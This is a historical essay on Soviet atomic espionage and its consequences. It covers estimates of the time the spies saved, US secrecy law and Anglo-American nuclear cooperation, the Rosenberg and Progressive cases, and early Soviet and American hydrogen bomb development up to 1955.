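The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design on 24 September 1951. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, gives its yield as 38 kilotons, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives its weight as half that of the Nagasaki type. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some retired intelligence officers claimed that spies rather than scientists had given the country its bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject this claim in *The Khariton version* (1993). *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) traces the physics behind the 1949 device through Soviet documents that begin in 1939.

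All four men came from the weapons program or had close ties to it, so they had a stake in the physicists' reputation. But the 1951 bomb supports their view of the physicists' ability, since its designers had no American bomb of that weight and yield to copy. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the designers built it after analyzing the American design on paper, and with reactors already making plutonium.

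### What the Smyth Report added

The Soviet program also learned from the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the bomb, which it had translated by the end of 1945. Shamberg credits the report with the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion as the main method of enriching uranium. This probably overstates its influence, since Kurchatov had concluded from stolen papers in July 1943 that diffusion was the main American method. The report gave him a second source, which Soviet leaders had less reason to suspect of being planted. It did not include instructions for building the machinery. The filters needed about a million pores per square centimeter, and nine Soviet institutions competed to develop them.

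The sentence on reactor poisoning that the editors cut from the second version may have mattered more for the first bomb. Poisoning is worst in reactors that run at high power. It shut down Hanford's first reactor in September 1944, and the engineers could restart it for full production only because they had left room for extra fuel. A designer who did not expect the problem might have built a reactor too small to keep running. Soviet work on a production reactor began in March 1946, so a warning found by comparing the two texts could have come in time. Soviet agents may have reported the same thing, in which case Soviet designers learned little from the deletion.

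The Smyth Report also limits how much of the plutonium route can be credited to espionage. From August 1945 anyone could read in it that the Americans had made plutonium in graphite reactors and used it as an explosive. The hint Kurchatov received in March 1943 therefore put him at most 29 months ahead of a physicist who relied on published sources, and for nearly all of that time he had a tiny staff and almost no uranium.

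### The estimates of time saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the best-known official estimate in April 1951, concluding that four spies (Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and Nunn May) had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It argued mainly that they had spared the Soviets false leads. The Americans had built three plants to separate uranium-235, each using a different process, and after the war they relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs had worked on. The committee also argued that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, their own program would probably have been at least 18 months further along by 1951.

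This reasoning has several weak points. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo passed on anything before he fled in 1950, a year after the Soviet test. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so knowledge of gaseous diffusion could not have sped it up, although it could have helped the Soviets build a stockpile, which the committee was also considering. The American comparison assumes a country that had plenty of uranium and industry and lacked only instructions, but General Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin, and Kurchatov had to wait for ore.

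Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had given a similar figure five months earlier. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reports his view that Fuchs alone had speeded up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This explains why Fuchs was so valuable, but it doesn't show how long Soviet scientists would have needed to find the same answers.

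William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter whom the Army had allowed to cover the bomb project, gave a much higher estimate. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy quotes him as saying that Fuchs's former colleagues put the saving at a year or more, but that he was convinced it was at least three years and perhaps ten. Laurence had predicted in November 1948 that the Soviets would need about four more years. That forecast was too long by almost exactly three years, the same as his minimum estimate of the saving.

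Russian estimates tend to be lower. An article on Libmonster reports that "many competent scientists" think Fuchs's information saved the Soviet project a year at most.

Historians with access to Soviet sources have mostly stayed close to the official American range. Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), puts the saving at about two years, which is roughly the gap between the copied bomb and the Soviet-designed one. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, because it already had strong physicists, radiochemists and engineers. The saving would then be one and a half to three years. Gordin, however, allows in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that espionage may have saved no time at all, given how much the Soviets had to check. He thinks its main benefit was to reduce uncertainty.

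### What American forecasters expected

American forecasts look like a possible check on these estimates because they left out spying. Gordin found that none of the main forecasts took it into account, and that even Groves, who knew the most about Soviet espionage, seems not to have considered it. The table gives the dates that Gordin and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) report, with forecasts stated as a number of years converted to calendar dates.

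| Forecaster | When made | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
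| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Before the test | January 1951 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |

The last of these forecasts came out five days before the Soviet test. Subtracting 1949 from the forecast years would give a saving of between one year and more than twenty, but the forecasts differ because of mistakes unrelated to spying.

CIA analysts made their biggest mistake about uranium, by relying on prewar geological surveys that showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. From the end of 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviets. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, and the only plausible use for that much was refining uranium. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that the calcium could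 support up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but set this result aside because it didn't fit the surveys. They were wrong to concentrate on Soviet territory. According to Shamberg's figures, mines in Eastern Europe supplied about 1,630 tons of uranium from 1947 to 1949, four times as much as the Central Asian mines.

Groves made a different mistake. Gordin thinks Groves was right that the uranium shortage and ruined industry would slow the Soviets down, but did not allow for what Stalin could do about them. Stalin could take factories from occupied countries, divert resources from the civilian economy and use prisoners as labor. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. The physicists' lower forecasts came closer because the physics was the one part of the job that coercion could not speed up, though they had not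 allowed for the time that stolen information could save.

### Why a stolen design may save no time

A stolen document speeds up a bomb program only if it shortens the slowest task. In an invented example, a state's scientists need five years to design a weapon unaided, or two years with stolen drawings. Producing fissile material takes four years by the right route, but without a hint the state first spends three years on the wrong one. Both tasks start together, so the bomb is ready when the slower one is finished.

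| Illustrative case | Material ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stolen information | Year 7 | Year 5 | Year 7 | n/a |
| Stolen design only | Year 7 | Year 2 | Year 7 | None |
| Hint about the route only | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Both | Year 4 | Year 2 | Year 4 | 3 years |

In this case, a one-sentence hint about the right route saves two years. Thousands of pages of stolen drawings save nothing without that hint, but once the state has it, design becomes the slower task and the drawings save another year. This dependence makes it hard to divide the credit for the Soviet bomb among individual spies. Fuchs's description of implosion, for example, was more useful because Kurchatov had already chosen plutonium.

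### Testing the estimates against the dates

The Soviet program moved from its first reactor to its first bomb at almost the same speed as the American one.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction in a reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First large production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
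| Time from first reactor to test | 31 months | 32 months |

An analyst who knew when the first Soviet reactor started, and assumed the Soviets would take as long as the Americans to get from first reactor to first bomb test, would have predicted a test in early August 1949. But Stalin kept the reactor secret. In June 1947, CIA analysts made much the same calculation. They guessed that the Soviets had just got a small pilot reactor working, and concluded that the earliest possible test date was January 1950.

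Stolen information did not make the Soviets faster than the Americans over this stretch, but it may have made up for weaker industry. Nobody knows how much time it saved, but if an unaided Soviet program would have been a third slower than the American one, for example, it would have needed about 41 months instead of 32, a difference of nine months.

The supply of plutonium limited progress in the final stage, and a finished design could not have been used before August 1949. The production reactor reached full power on 22 June 1948, but breakdowns forced the operators to close it for repairs from January to late March 1949. The separation plant delivered its first product in February, and chemists had made only 8.7 grams of plutonium metal by mid-April. The two plutonium hemispheres for the bomb were ready at the beginning of August, and the test followed within four weeks.

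The designers at Arzamas-16 therefore had about 40 months, from April 1946 to August 1949, before anyone could have built a bomb from their design. Los Alamos had needed about 27 months from its opening to the first test. If Khariton's group could have designed an implosion bomb unaided in 40 months, the stolen design saved no time. If the group would have needed five years, it saved about 20 months. Khariton had fewer people and worse equipment than Oppenheimer, which makes the longer figure more likely, but he also had to wait longer for plutonium and knew that a bomb was possible.

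Until the first Soviet chain reaction in December 1946, the main obstacle was a shortage of uranium. Soviet industry had learned to make suitable graphite by August 1945, more than a year before Kurchatov had enough uranium for a reactor. The stolen reports on reactor physics that arrived in 1943 could hardly have shortened that wait, but they may have saved time by making officials willing to start the next step before finishing the last. Engineers began designing the production reactor nine months before the chain reaction, and construction of the plutonium complex also began in 1946. Some of the officials' confidence came from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, so espionage deserves only part of the credit for any time saved this way.

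Given these dates, a saving of about a year is easy to believe. Two years is possible if the bomb design would otherwise have been ready well after the plutonium, or if the project would have stayed with uranium-235 until the Smyth Report appeared. The estimates of three years or more are hard to reconcile with the Soviet designers' test of a better bomb of their own in 1951. Gordin's suggestion that the stolen material saved no time can't be ruled out, but Soviet designers would then have had to solve implosion by themselves before the summer of 1949, with almost no room for a failed test.

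### Did the earlier bomb affect Stalin's decision on Korea?

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, depended on Soviet weapons and had asked for Stalin's permission. Some historians argue that Stalin would not have taken the risk if the United States had still been the only country with the bomb, which would make the atomic spies partly responsible for the war.

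A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with Kim in April 1950, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby has published, is direct evidence that Stalin was thinking about the bomb. It records why he thought conditions had changed. He spoke mainly of the Communist victory in China and China's new alliance with the Soviet Union. He also believed that the Americans were inclined not to intervene, and that the Soviet bomb strengthened this inclination.

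The order of events suggests that the bomb was not the deciding factor in Stalin's decision to support a North Korean attack. The Soviet leadership rejected an attack on 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the bomb test, and Stalin did not signal that he was willing to help until the end of January 1950. In those four months, the Chinese Communists proclaimed their new state, and US Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly left South Korea outside the line the United States would defend. The Soviet Union still had a few bombs at most.

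The argument also depends on how much time espionage saved. Stalin's talks with Kim took place less than eight months after the test. If spying saved only six months, Stalin would have had a bomb by then anyway. If it saved a year or more, he would have had to decide without one, and might have refused, waited, or gone ahead because of China. The bomb probably made Stalin somewhat bolder in 1950, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that the Korean War would not have happened without the spies.

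## How the spy cases changed secrecy law and allied cooperation, 1945 to 1979

The atomic spies were exposed too late to keep the wartime secrets from the Soviet Union. Their exposure had more effect on American law and on Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and then lost access to most of what the Americans knew. The two countries did not resume a full exchange of weapon secrets until 1958.

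### Promises that Congress had not seen

The wartime partnership rested on the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943. Each side promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or telling a third country about it. The agreement did not mention security clearances, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that the agencies doing the work settled those among themselves. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. They kept both agreements secret, and leading senators learned the Quebec terms only in 1947.

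After Igor Gouzenko defected in Ottawa in September 1945, the FBI and MI5 each sent agents to interview him, according to *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help*, and by the end of the month the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, had told President Harry Truman about the spy ring. In November, Truman, King and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, nevertheless signed a statement in favor of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. At this stage, knowing about the spies had not turned the American government against sharing.

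### How Congress came to write the Atomic Energy Act

War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill, which Congress received in October 1945. Scientists from the bomb project led the opposition, objecting to military control and to the bill's strict security rules. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information.

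The public knew nothing about Gouzenko until 3 February 1946, when the columnist Drew Pearson told radio listeners about a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Canadian police detained suspects twelve days later. A Canadian royal commission produced interim reports dated 2 and 15 March (Government of Canada, 1946), and British police arrested Allan Nunn May on 4 March. In April, according to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), McMahon's committee added a "draconian" secrecy provision to his bill, which created the category of Restricted Data. The bill became law on 1 August.

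Pearson's source may have been General Groves, who wanted tight controls. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), treats this as settled and suggests that the category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked the story while Congress was at work on the law. The historian Gregg Herken, in *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, writes only that Groves may have been the source. If Groves did leak the story, he used a real security failure, for which he was partly responsible, to win the law he wanted.

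### What the Act did

Officials call Restricted Data "born classified" because, unlike most American secrets, it is secret without an official's decision. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined it as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that the data need not belong to the government. A physicist with no clearance could legally work out a bomb design at home, but could not legally share it with anyone who lacked authorization.

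Under the Act, anyone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison. A court could impose life imprisonment or death only if the offender had meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Someone who lacked that intent but had reason to believe the information would be used for either purpose faced up to ten years. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who was to have access to Restricted Data.

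The Act made no exception for allies. It banned any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The penalties applied to helping "any foreign nation", so an American engineer who explained a plutonium plant to a British colleague risked prison. The Quebec Agreement did not override the Act, because only a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement later approved by Congress could do so.

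### How much the spy news mattered

The timing suggests that the spy news influenced Congress. McMahon's December draft protected the free exchange of basic science, and his committee rewrote it within three months of Pearson's broadcast. But several arguments for strict control predated the broadcast. The War Department's bill had proposed tight security four months earlier. In January 1946 a witness told senators that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The same month, Senator Edwin Johnson said he could not recall any physicist testifying that peaceful and military uses could be separated. These arguments were enough to undermine McMahon's separate treatment of basic science, even without the spy news. Quist concludes that legislators already thought the Espionage Act of 1917 too weak to protect atomic information and that the spy news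 reinforced their concern.

The spies probably had less to do with the exclusion of Britain. Many Americans regarded the bomb as a national possession, and Congress did not know that Roosevelt had promised to share it. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been saying so partly to be polite, but ignorance of the agreement does explain why nobody wrote an exception for Britain. Truman's position had also hardened. In April 1946, before the Act passed, he refused Attlee's request for help in building atomic plants, saying that their November 1945 statement did not require it.

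Nunn May was a British scientist whom the British government had cleared, so the news about him could only have made an exception for Britain harder to defend. The spy news probably made the Act's secrecy rules harsher and easier to pass, but Britain would probably have lost most of its access even without it.

### Fuchs and the failed talks of 1949 and 1950

Under the wartime arrangements, the United States and Britain bought uranium jointly and shared it, but by 1947 the American plants needed more than their share. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada reached a partial agreement known as the modus vivendi. Britain let the United States have more of the ore and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it received information on subjects such as reactor design and health and safety, but not on weapons.

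Wider talks began in September 1949, the month Truman announced the Soviet test. The Americans offered to share weapon information and supply some finished bombs if Britain concentrated production in North America and sent leading scientists to work there. The British wanted to keep some production of their own. Any agreement would also have needed approval from Congress, where opposition was strong. The talks were still under way in February 1950, when police arrested Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory. After that, no American official could argue that British security was good enough. The arrest ended the talks, though they might well have failed without it. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that they remained frozen for the rest of his time in office.

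Bruno Pontecorvo, also from Harwell, fled that September, which made things worse. British officials had vetted people mainly by checking their names against security files. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that the British had known since 1941 of Gestapo reports naming Fuchs as a Communist but had no way to check them. Under American pressure, Britain adopted positive vetting in the early 1950s for people with access to the most sensitive secrets. Investigators now questioned candidates, interviewed people who knew them and looked into their past.

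When asked in Parliament in June 1951 whether anyone else might do what Fuchs and Nunn May had done, Attlee replied, "How on earth can anybody know that?" (Hansard, 1951).

### The Rosenberg sentences

A New York jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiracy to commit espionage on 29 March 1951, and a week later Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced them to death. He told them that by giving the Soviets the bomb years early they had caused the Communist attack in Korea, with more than 50,000 casualties. Kaufman assumed that the spying had saved the Soviets a lot of time and had directly affected Stalin's decision, but the evidence that it affected his decision is weak.

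The spies' sentences bore little relation to the damage they did. Kaufman linked the Rosenbergs to the bomb through David Greenglass. In a report published the month the Rosenbergs were sentenced, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Greenglass as the least effective of the four spies it studied. Greenglass received fifteen years and his courier, Harry Gold, thirty. The committee thought Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history, but he received fourteen years in Britain, the maximum under British law for passing secrets to a country that was not an enemy. Theodore Hall was never tried. Julius Rosenberg, who had also recruited Russell McNutt, was more important than the court knew, but Soviet files show only a minor role for Ethel.

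The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 almost saved Julius and Ethel Rosenberg from execution. Prosecutors had charged them under the Espionage Act because their atomic spying took place during the war, and that law let a judge impose a death sentence without a jury's recommendation. In June 1953, lawyers argued that the conspiracy had continued after August 1946, so the newer law, which required a jury's recommendation, should apply. Justice William O. Douglas halted the executions to allow time to consider the argument. The full Supreme Court overruled him two days later, on 19 June, and the Rosenbergs were executed that evening.

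The executions could not have deterred the wartime spies, who had finished their work years earlier, but may have deterred later ones. The executions also gave any spy already at work a strong reason not to confess, and confessions had exposed most of the chain from Fuchs to the Rosenbergs.

### How Britain got back in

Congress relaxed the Act in stages. A 1951 amendment allowed the president to share some information on reactors, refining uranium and producing fissile material if he certified that this would not endanger American security. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy, while American companies were asking for access to reactor technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* served both purposes. Officials had been able to release only information that would not adversely affect national security, but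 the new law let them release information if doing so posed no "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. It also allowed the United States to tell allies enough about the size, power and effects of its weapons for joint military planning, but not to share the important parts of their design.

Britain had gone ahead alone, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to restore cooperation. In July 1958 Congress permitted the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the law changed.

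That condition kept the risk low, since the Americans were giving design secrets to a state that had shown it could manage without them. The agreement remains in force and covers weapon designs, nuclear materials and components. Its provisions on transferring materials and equipment needed periodic renewal until 2024, when the two governments amended the agreement to remove the expiry date.

### Did the stricter system work?

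The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote in April 1951 that, as far as was known, American defenses had not been breached since mid-1946, although there had been further breaches in the British program. The committee had an interest in this conclusion, since the period it praised began with the law that had created it, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The claim came into doubt almost at once, when the British diplomat Donald Maclean, a long-standing Soviet agent, fled to the Soviet Union on 25 May 1951. While serving in Washington until 1948, he had been a secretary of the committee that managed atomic cooperation among the allies, and he had a pass to the headquarters of the Atomic Energy Commission. He could have told Moscow about uranium supplies, which help in estimating how many bombs a country can build, though he had little access to designs. In November 1947 he and Fuchs attended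 a conference in Washington on which atomic secrets the allies could safely release. Both men could count as British failures, but some of the secrets they saw were American.

The committee also misjudged how much it didn't know. It named three of the nine best-documented agents who had spied on the wartime bomb effort. The public didn't learn about some of the others for more than fifty years, and an agent recruited in 1948 could have stayed hidden just as long.

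Even so, historians have not found anyone comparable to Fuchs or Hall inside the American program between 1946 and 1951, despite the release of the cables and of notes from KGB files. The committee's explanation is plausible. In wartime, security officers had to hide the bomb's existence and spread their efforts over some 200,000 people. After Hiroshima they could concentrate on the few hundred who knew enough to matter. FBI investigations also made it harder for someone with known Communist ties to get in, though not necessarily for a careful spy. Fuchs and Pontecorvo were both known for scrupulously obeying security rules.

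Soviet espionage would have declined after 1945 even under the old rules, and nobody can say how much of the decline the new rules caused. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet spies in the United States, went to the FBI late in 1945, soon after Gouzenko's defection, and Moscow broke off contact with many of its American sources. The wartime alliance, which had helped some agents justify their spying, ended at about the same time.

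### What secrecy cost

Exclusion forced Britain to repeat work the allies had already done, including some by its own scientists at Los Alamos. It built its own reactors, plutonium plant and bomb while short of money. The United States also lost a partner. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, American scientists on the wartime project agreed almost unanimously that they could not have finished the bomb in time without British and Canadian help. The Soviet Union already had much of the wartime information that the law now kept from the British.

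The search for disloyal scientists also did harm, as the case of Qian Xuesen shows. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, had come to the United States as a student in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the war. In June 1950, four months after Fuchs's arrest, the Army withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody ever proved that he had spied.

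When Qian tried to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officials detained him. The government then ordered him deported for having been a Communist, but refused to let him leave because of his technical knowledge. He spent about five years under restrictions near Los Angeles while that knowledge went out of date. In 1955 the United States let him go, during negotiations in which China released captured American airmen.

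The next year the Chinese government put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when the case began, called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done. China would probably have built missiles without him, because the Soviet Union supplied rockets and specialists in the late 1950s, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. But Qian knew how to organize research and train engineers, skills that no one could have learned from the seized papers. The delay made his knowledge of American secrets less valuable, but he still had those skills.

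### The *Progressive* case

For three decades the U.S. government controlled privately produced nuclear information mostly by asking publishers and companies to cooperate. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment centrifuges at the commission's request.

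*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to comply in 1979. Its writer Howard Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedias, including an article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Morland wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about weapons. The government sued, arguing that his article contained Restricted Data regardless of where he had found the information.

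American courts treat an order against publication, known as a prior restraint, as unconstitutional unless the government meets a very demanding test. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research, says the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The judge in the *Progressive* case granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that wrongly granting one would infringe free speech, but wrongly refusing one could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

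The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared that November. By suing, the government had drawn attention to the article and in effect confirmed that its drawings were accurate. No higher court ruled on whether "born classified" information can be kept out of print. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, so the government's power to stop publication remains largely untested.

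### Rules that outlast their reasons

Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* that nuclear secrecy has survived the conditions that produced it. He treats secrecy as a "regime", meaning the ideas, routines and organizations through which people try to put it into practice (Rindzevičiūtė 2023, in *Roundtable 15-11*). This helps to explain why secrecy persists, since an organization that employs people to guard information does not disappear when the information gets out.

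Compartmentalization is an early example. Quist traces it to the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that ran weapons research from 1940. The committee wanted to convince the armed forces that scientists could keep secrets. The Army kept the practice for the bomb project. The committee's secretary later wrote that the committee had probably taken compartmentalization too far.

Congress wrote the 1946 Act to protect an American monopoly on nuclear weapons that ended three years later. In 1954 it kept the principle that nuclear information is "born classified", meaning classified from the moment it is created. After the Cold War, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a great deal of information and disclosed that the government had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) observed that her disclosures stood, but that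 her successors behaved more like her predecessors than like her. Wellerstein, as quoted by Wilson, finds it most striking "that so little has changed".

His argument is stronger for the legal category as a whole than for each piece of information in it. Congress opened reactor technology to industry when companies wanted it, and let Britain have weapon designs when the armed forces wanted an ally's help. Members of the public who wanted information had no comparable influence. The remaining secrecy also came to serve a new purpose, keeping weapons from states and groups that did not yet have them. It is still reasonable to keep some information secret for that purpose. In June 2001 the energy secretary ruled that parts of a privately developed method for separating isotopes with lasers were Restricted Data. The monopoly had been gone for more than fifty years, but a cheaper way to enrich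 uranium would still help a country trying to build its first bomb.

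## Early hydrogen bomb secrets and how quickly they went out of date, 1946 to 1955

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American physicists discussed the idea from 1942 but had no workable design until March 1951. Klaus Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946. Besides the plutonium bomb, which had already worked, he described to the Soviets a hydrogen bomb design that turned out to be unworkable.

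### What Fuchs knew and passed on

Fuchs learned about a design later called the Classical Super, which the physicist Edward Teller favored. The design placed an atomic bomb at one end of a tube of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The bomb would heat the nearest deuterium until fusion started, and the reaction would spread down the tube. A longer tube would give a larger explosion, with no obvious upper limit.

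The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted in 1951 that Fuchs had known how American scientists were thinking about the hydrogen bomb and what they planned to do after the war. He had also worked on the bomb himself. In 1946 he and John von Neumann proposed a way to ignite the Super, which led to a secret patent application. Their scheme used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress some of the fuel. This process, called radiation implosion, later became the basis of modern hydrogen bombs. But Wellerstein (2019), in *John Wheeler’s H-bomb blues*, describes the 1946 scheme as somewhat confused, with radiation implosion playing only a minor part.

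Fuchs described the Super to the Soviets in September 1945. Two years later, after returning to Britain, he began meeting Alexander Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in London. In March 1948 he gave Feklisov a diagram and a detailed account that included the ignition scheme. The information was almost two years old by then, and Fuchs had little chance of getting anything newer, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut British scientists off from American weapons work.

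### Why the American approach failed

The Super needed a very powerful atomic bomb to ignite it and a large amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors had to produce. Even with both, calculations increasingly suggested that the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion supplied it, so the reaction would die out. When President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, nobody knew how to build one. A few days later the British announced that Fuchs had confessed, and newspapers reported that he might have given the Soviets the hydrogen bomb as well. Teller and others who had pressed for the weapon felt vindicated.

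Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made the breakthrough in March 1951. In their two-stage design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel to a very high density before the fuel ignites. Most designers had not considered using the radiation this way because they thought the first burst of it was useless and wanted to get rid of it.

A secret argument then began over how much Fuchs had given away. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that the new design was "almost exactly the opposite" of the one discussed in 1946. He argued that Americans could be glad if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, because the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort. Teller replied that the two designs were more similar than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on radiation implosion.

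*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that Teller and Bethe both had political reasons for their views. If Teller was right, the Soviets might be ahead, and J. Robert Oppenheimer and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb were to blame for the delay. If Bethe was right, Oppenheimer had been sensible not to support a design that could not work.

### The tests of 1951 to 1955

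The table gives the main tests that led to two-stage weapons in each country. A megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Test | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1951 | American "George" | 225 kilotons | An atomic bomb ignited a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike" | More than 10 megatons | The two-stage design worked, in a device far too heavy for an aircraft |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet RDS-6s | 400 kilotons | A bomb small enough for an aircraft got about a fifth of its energy from fusion |
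| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo" | 15 megatons | A two-stage device worked with solid fuel, which made practical bombs possible |
| 6 November 1955 | Soviet RDS-27 | Below the 1953 test | A version of RDS-6s worked without tritium |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | The Soviet two-stage design worked in a bomb dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet test of August 1953 caused alarm in Washington because Mike had been an experiment rather than a weapon. Mike's fuel had to stay liquid at very low temperatures, and the whole apparatus weighed about 80 tons. The Soviet device was about the size and weight of the Nagasaki bomb but 20 times as powerful. The Soviet Union appeared to have the first hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry.

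American scientists used fallout to find out what the Soviets had exploded. History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name* explains that the debris can show whether a bomb used uranium or plutonium, whether fusion took place, and whether fission and fusion began close together or apart. A panel led by Bethe concluded in September 1953 that the Soviet bomb had a single stage, with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Its designers called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Teller had proposed a similar design, the Alarm Clock, in 1946, but lost interest because its power could not be increased indefinitely.

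The Sloika compressed its fuel with chemical explosives, which were too weak to produce much fusion. Soviet designers planned a version of more than a megaton, but by mid-1954 they saw that it would be difficult to build without costly tritium. The two-stage bomb tested in November 1955 used about a quarter as much nuclear material as that larger Sloika, and its designers had set it to half its full power. After the test, Soviet officials had the few large Sloikas dismantled for their materials.

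The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen device just over three years before the Soviet Union did. The American lead had been four years for the atomic bomb, although the Soviets had far more useful stolen information about that weapon. By the 1950s they had working reactors, experienced designers and a government that paid for whatever they needed, so the shorter gap is not evidence that spies helped them more with the hydrogen bomb.

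### Where the Soviet two-stage design came from

The earliest known Soviet record of the two-stage idea is a short memo from January 1954, in which Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov proposed using an atomic bomb to compress what looks like a Sloika. The Soviets took 22 months to get from this memo to a successful test, compared with 20 months for the Americans after their own breakthrough.

Wellerstein and Geist argue that the memo shows how the Soviets could have reached the idea independently. The Sloika's main problem was that chemical explosives could not compress it enough, and an atomic bomb was an obvious, if difficult, replacement for them. In a 1955 theoretical report on the two-stage device, Soviet designers dated work on the principle to 1950. They succeeded only in early 1954, when they concluded that radiation could compress the fuel evenly.

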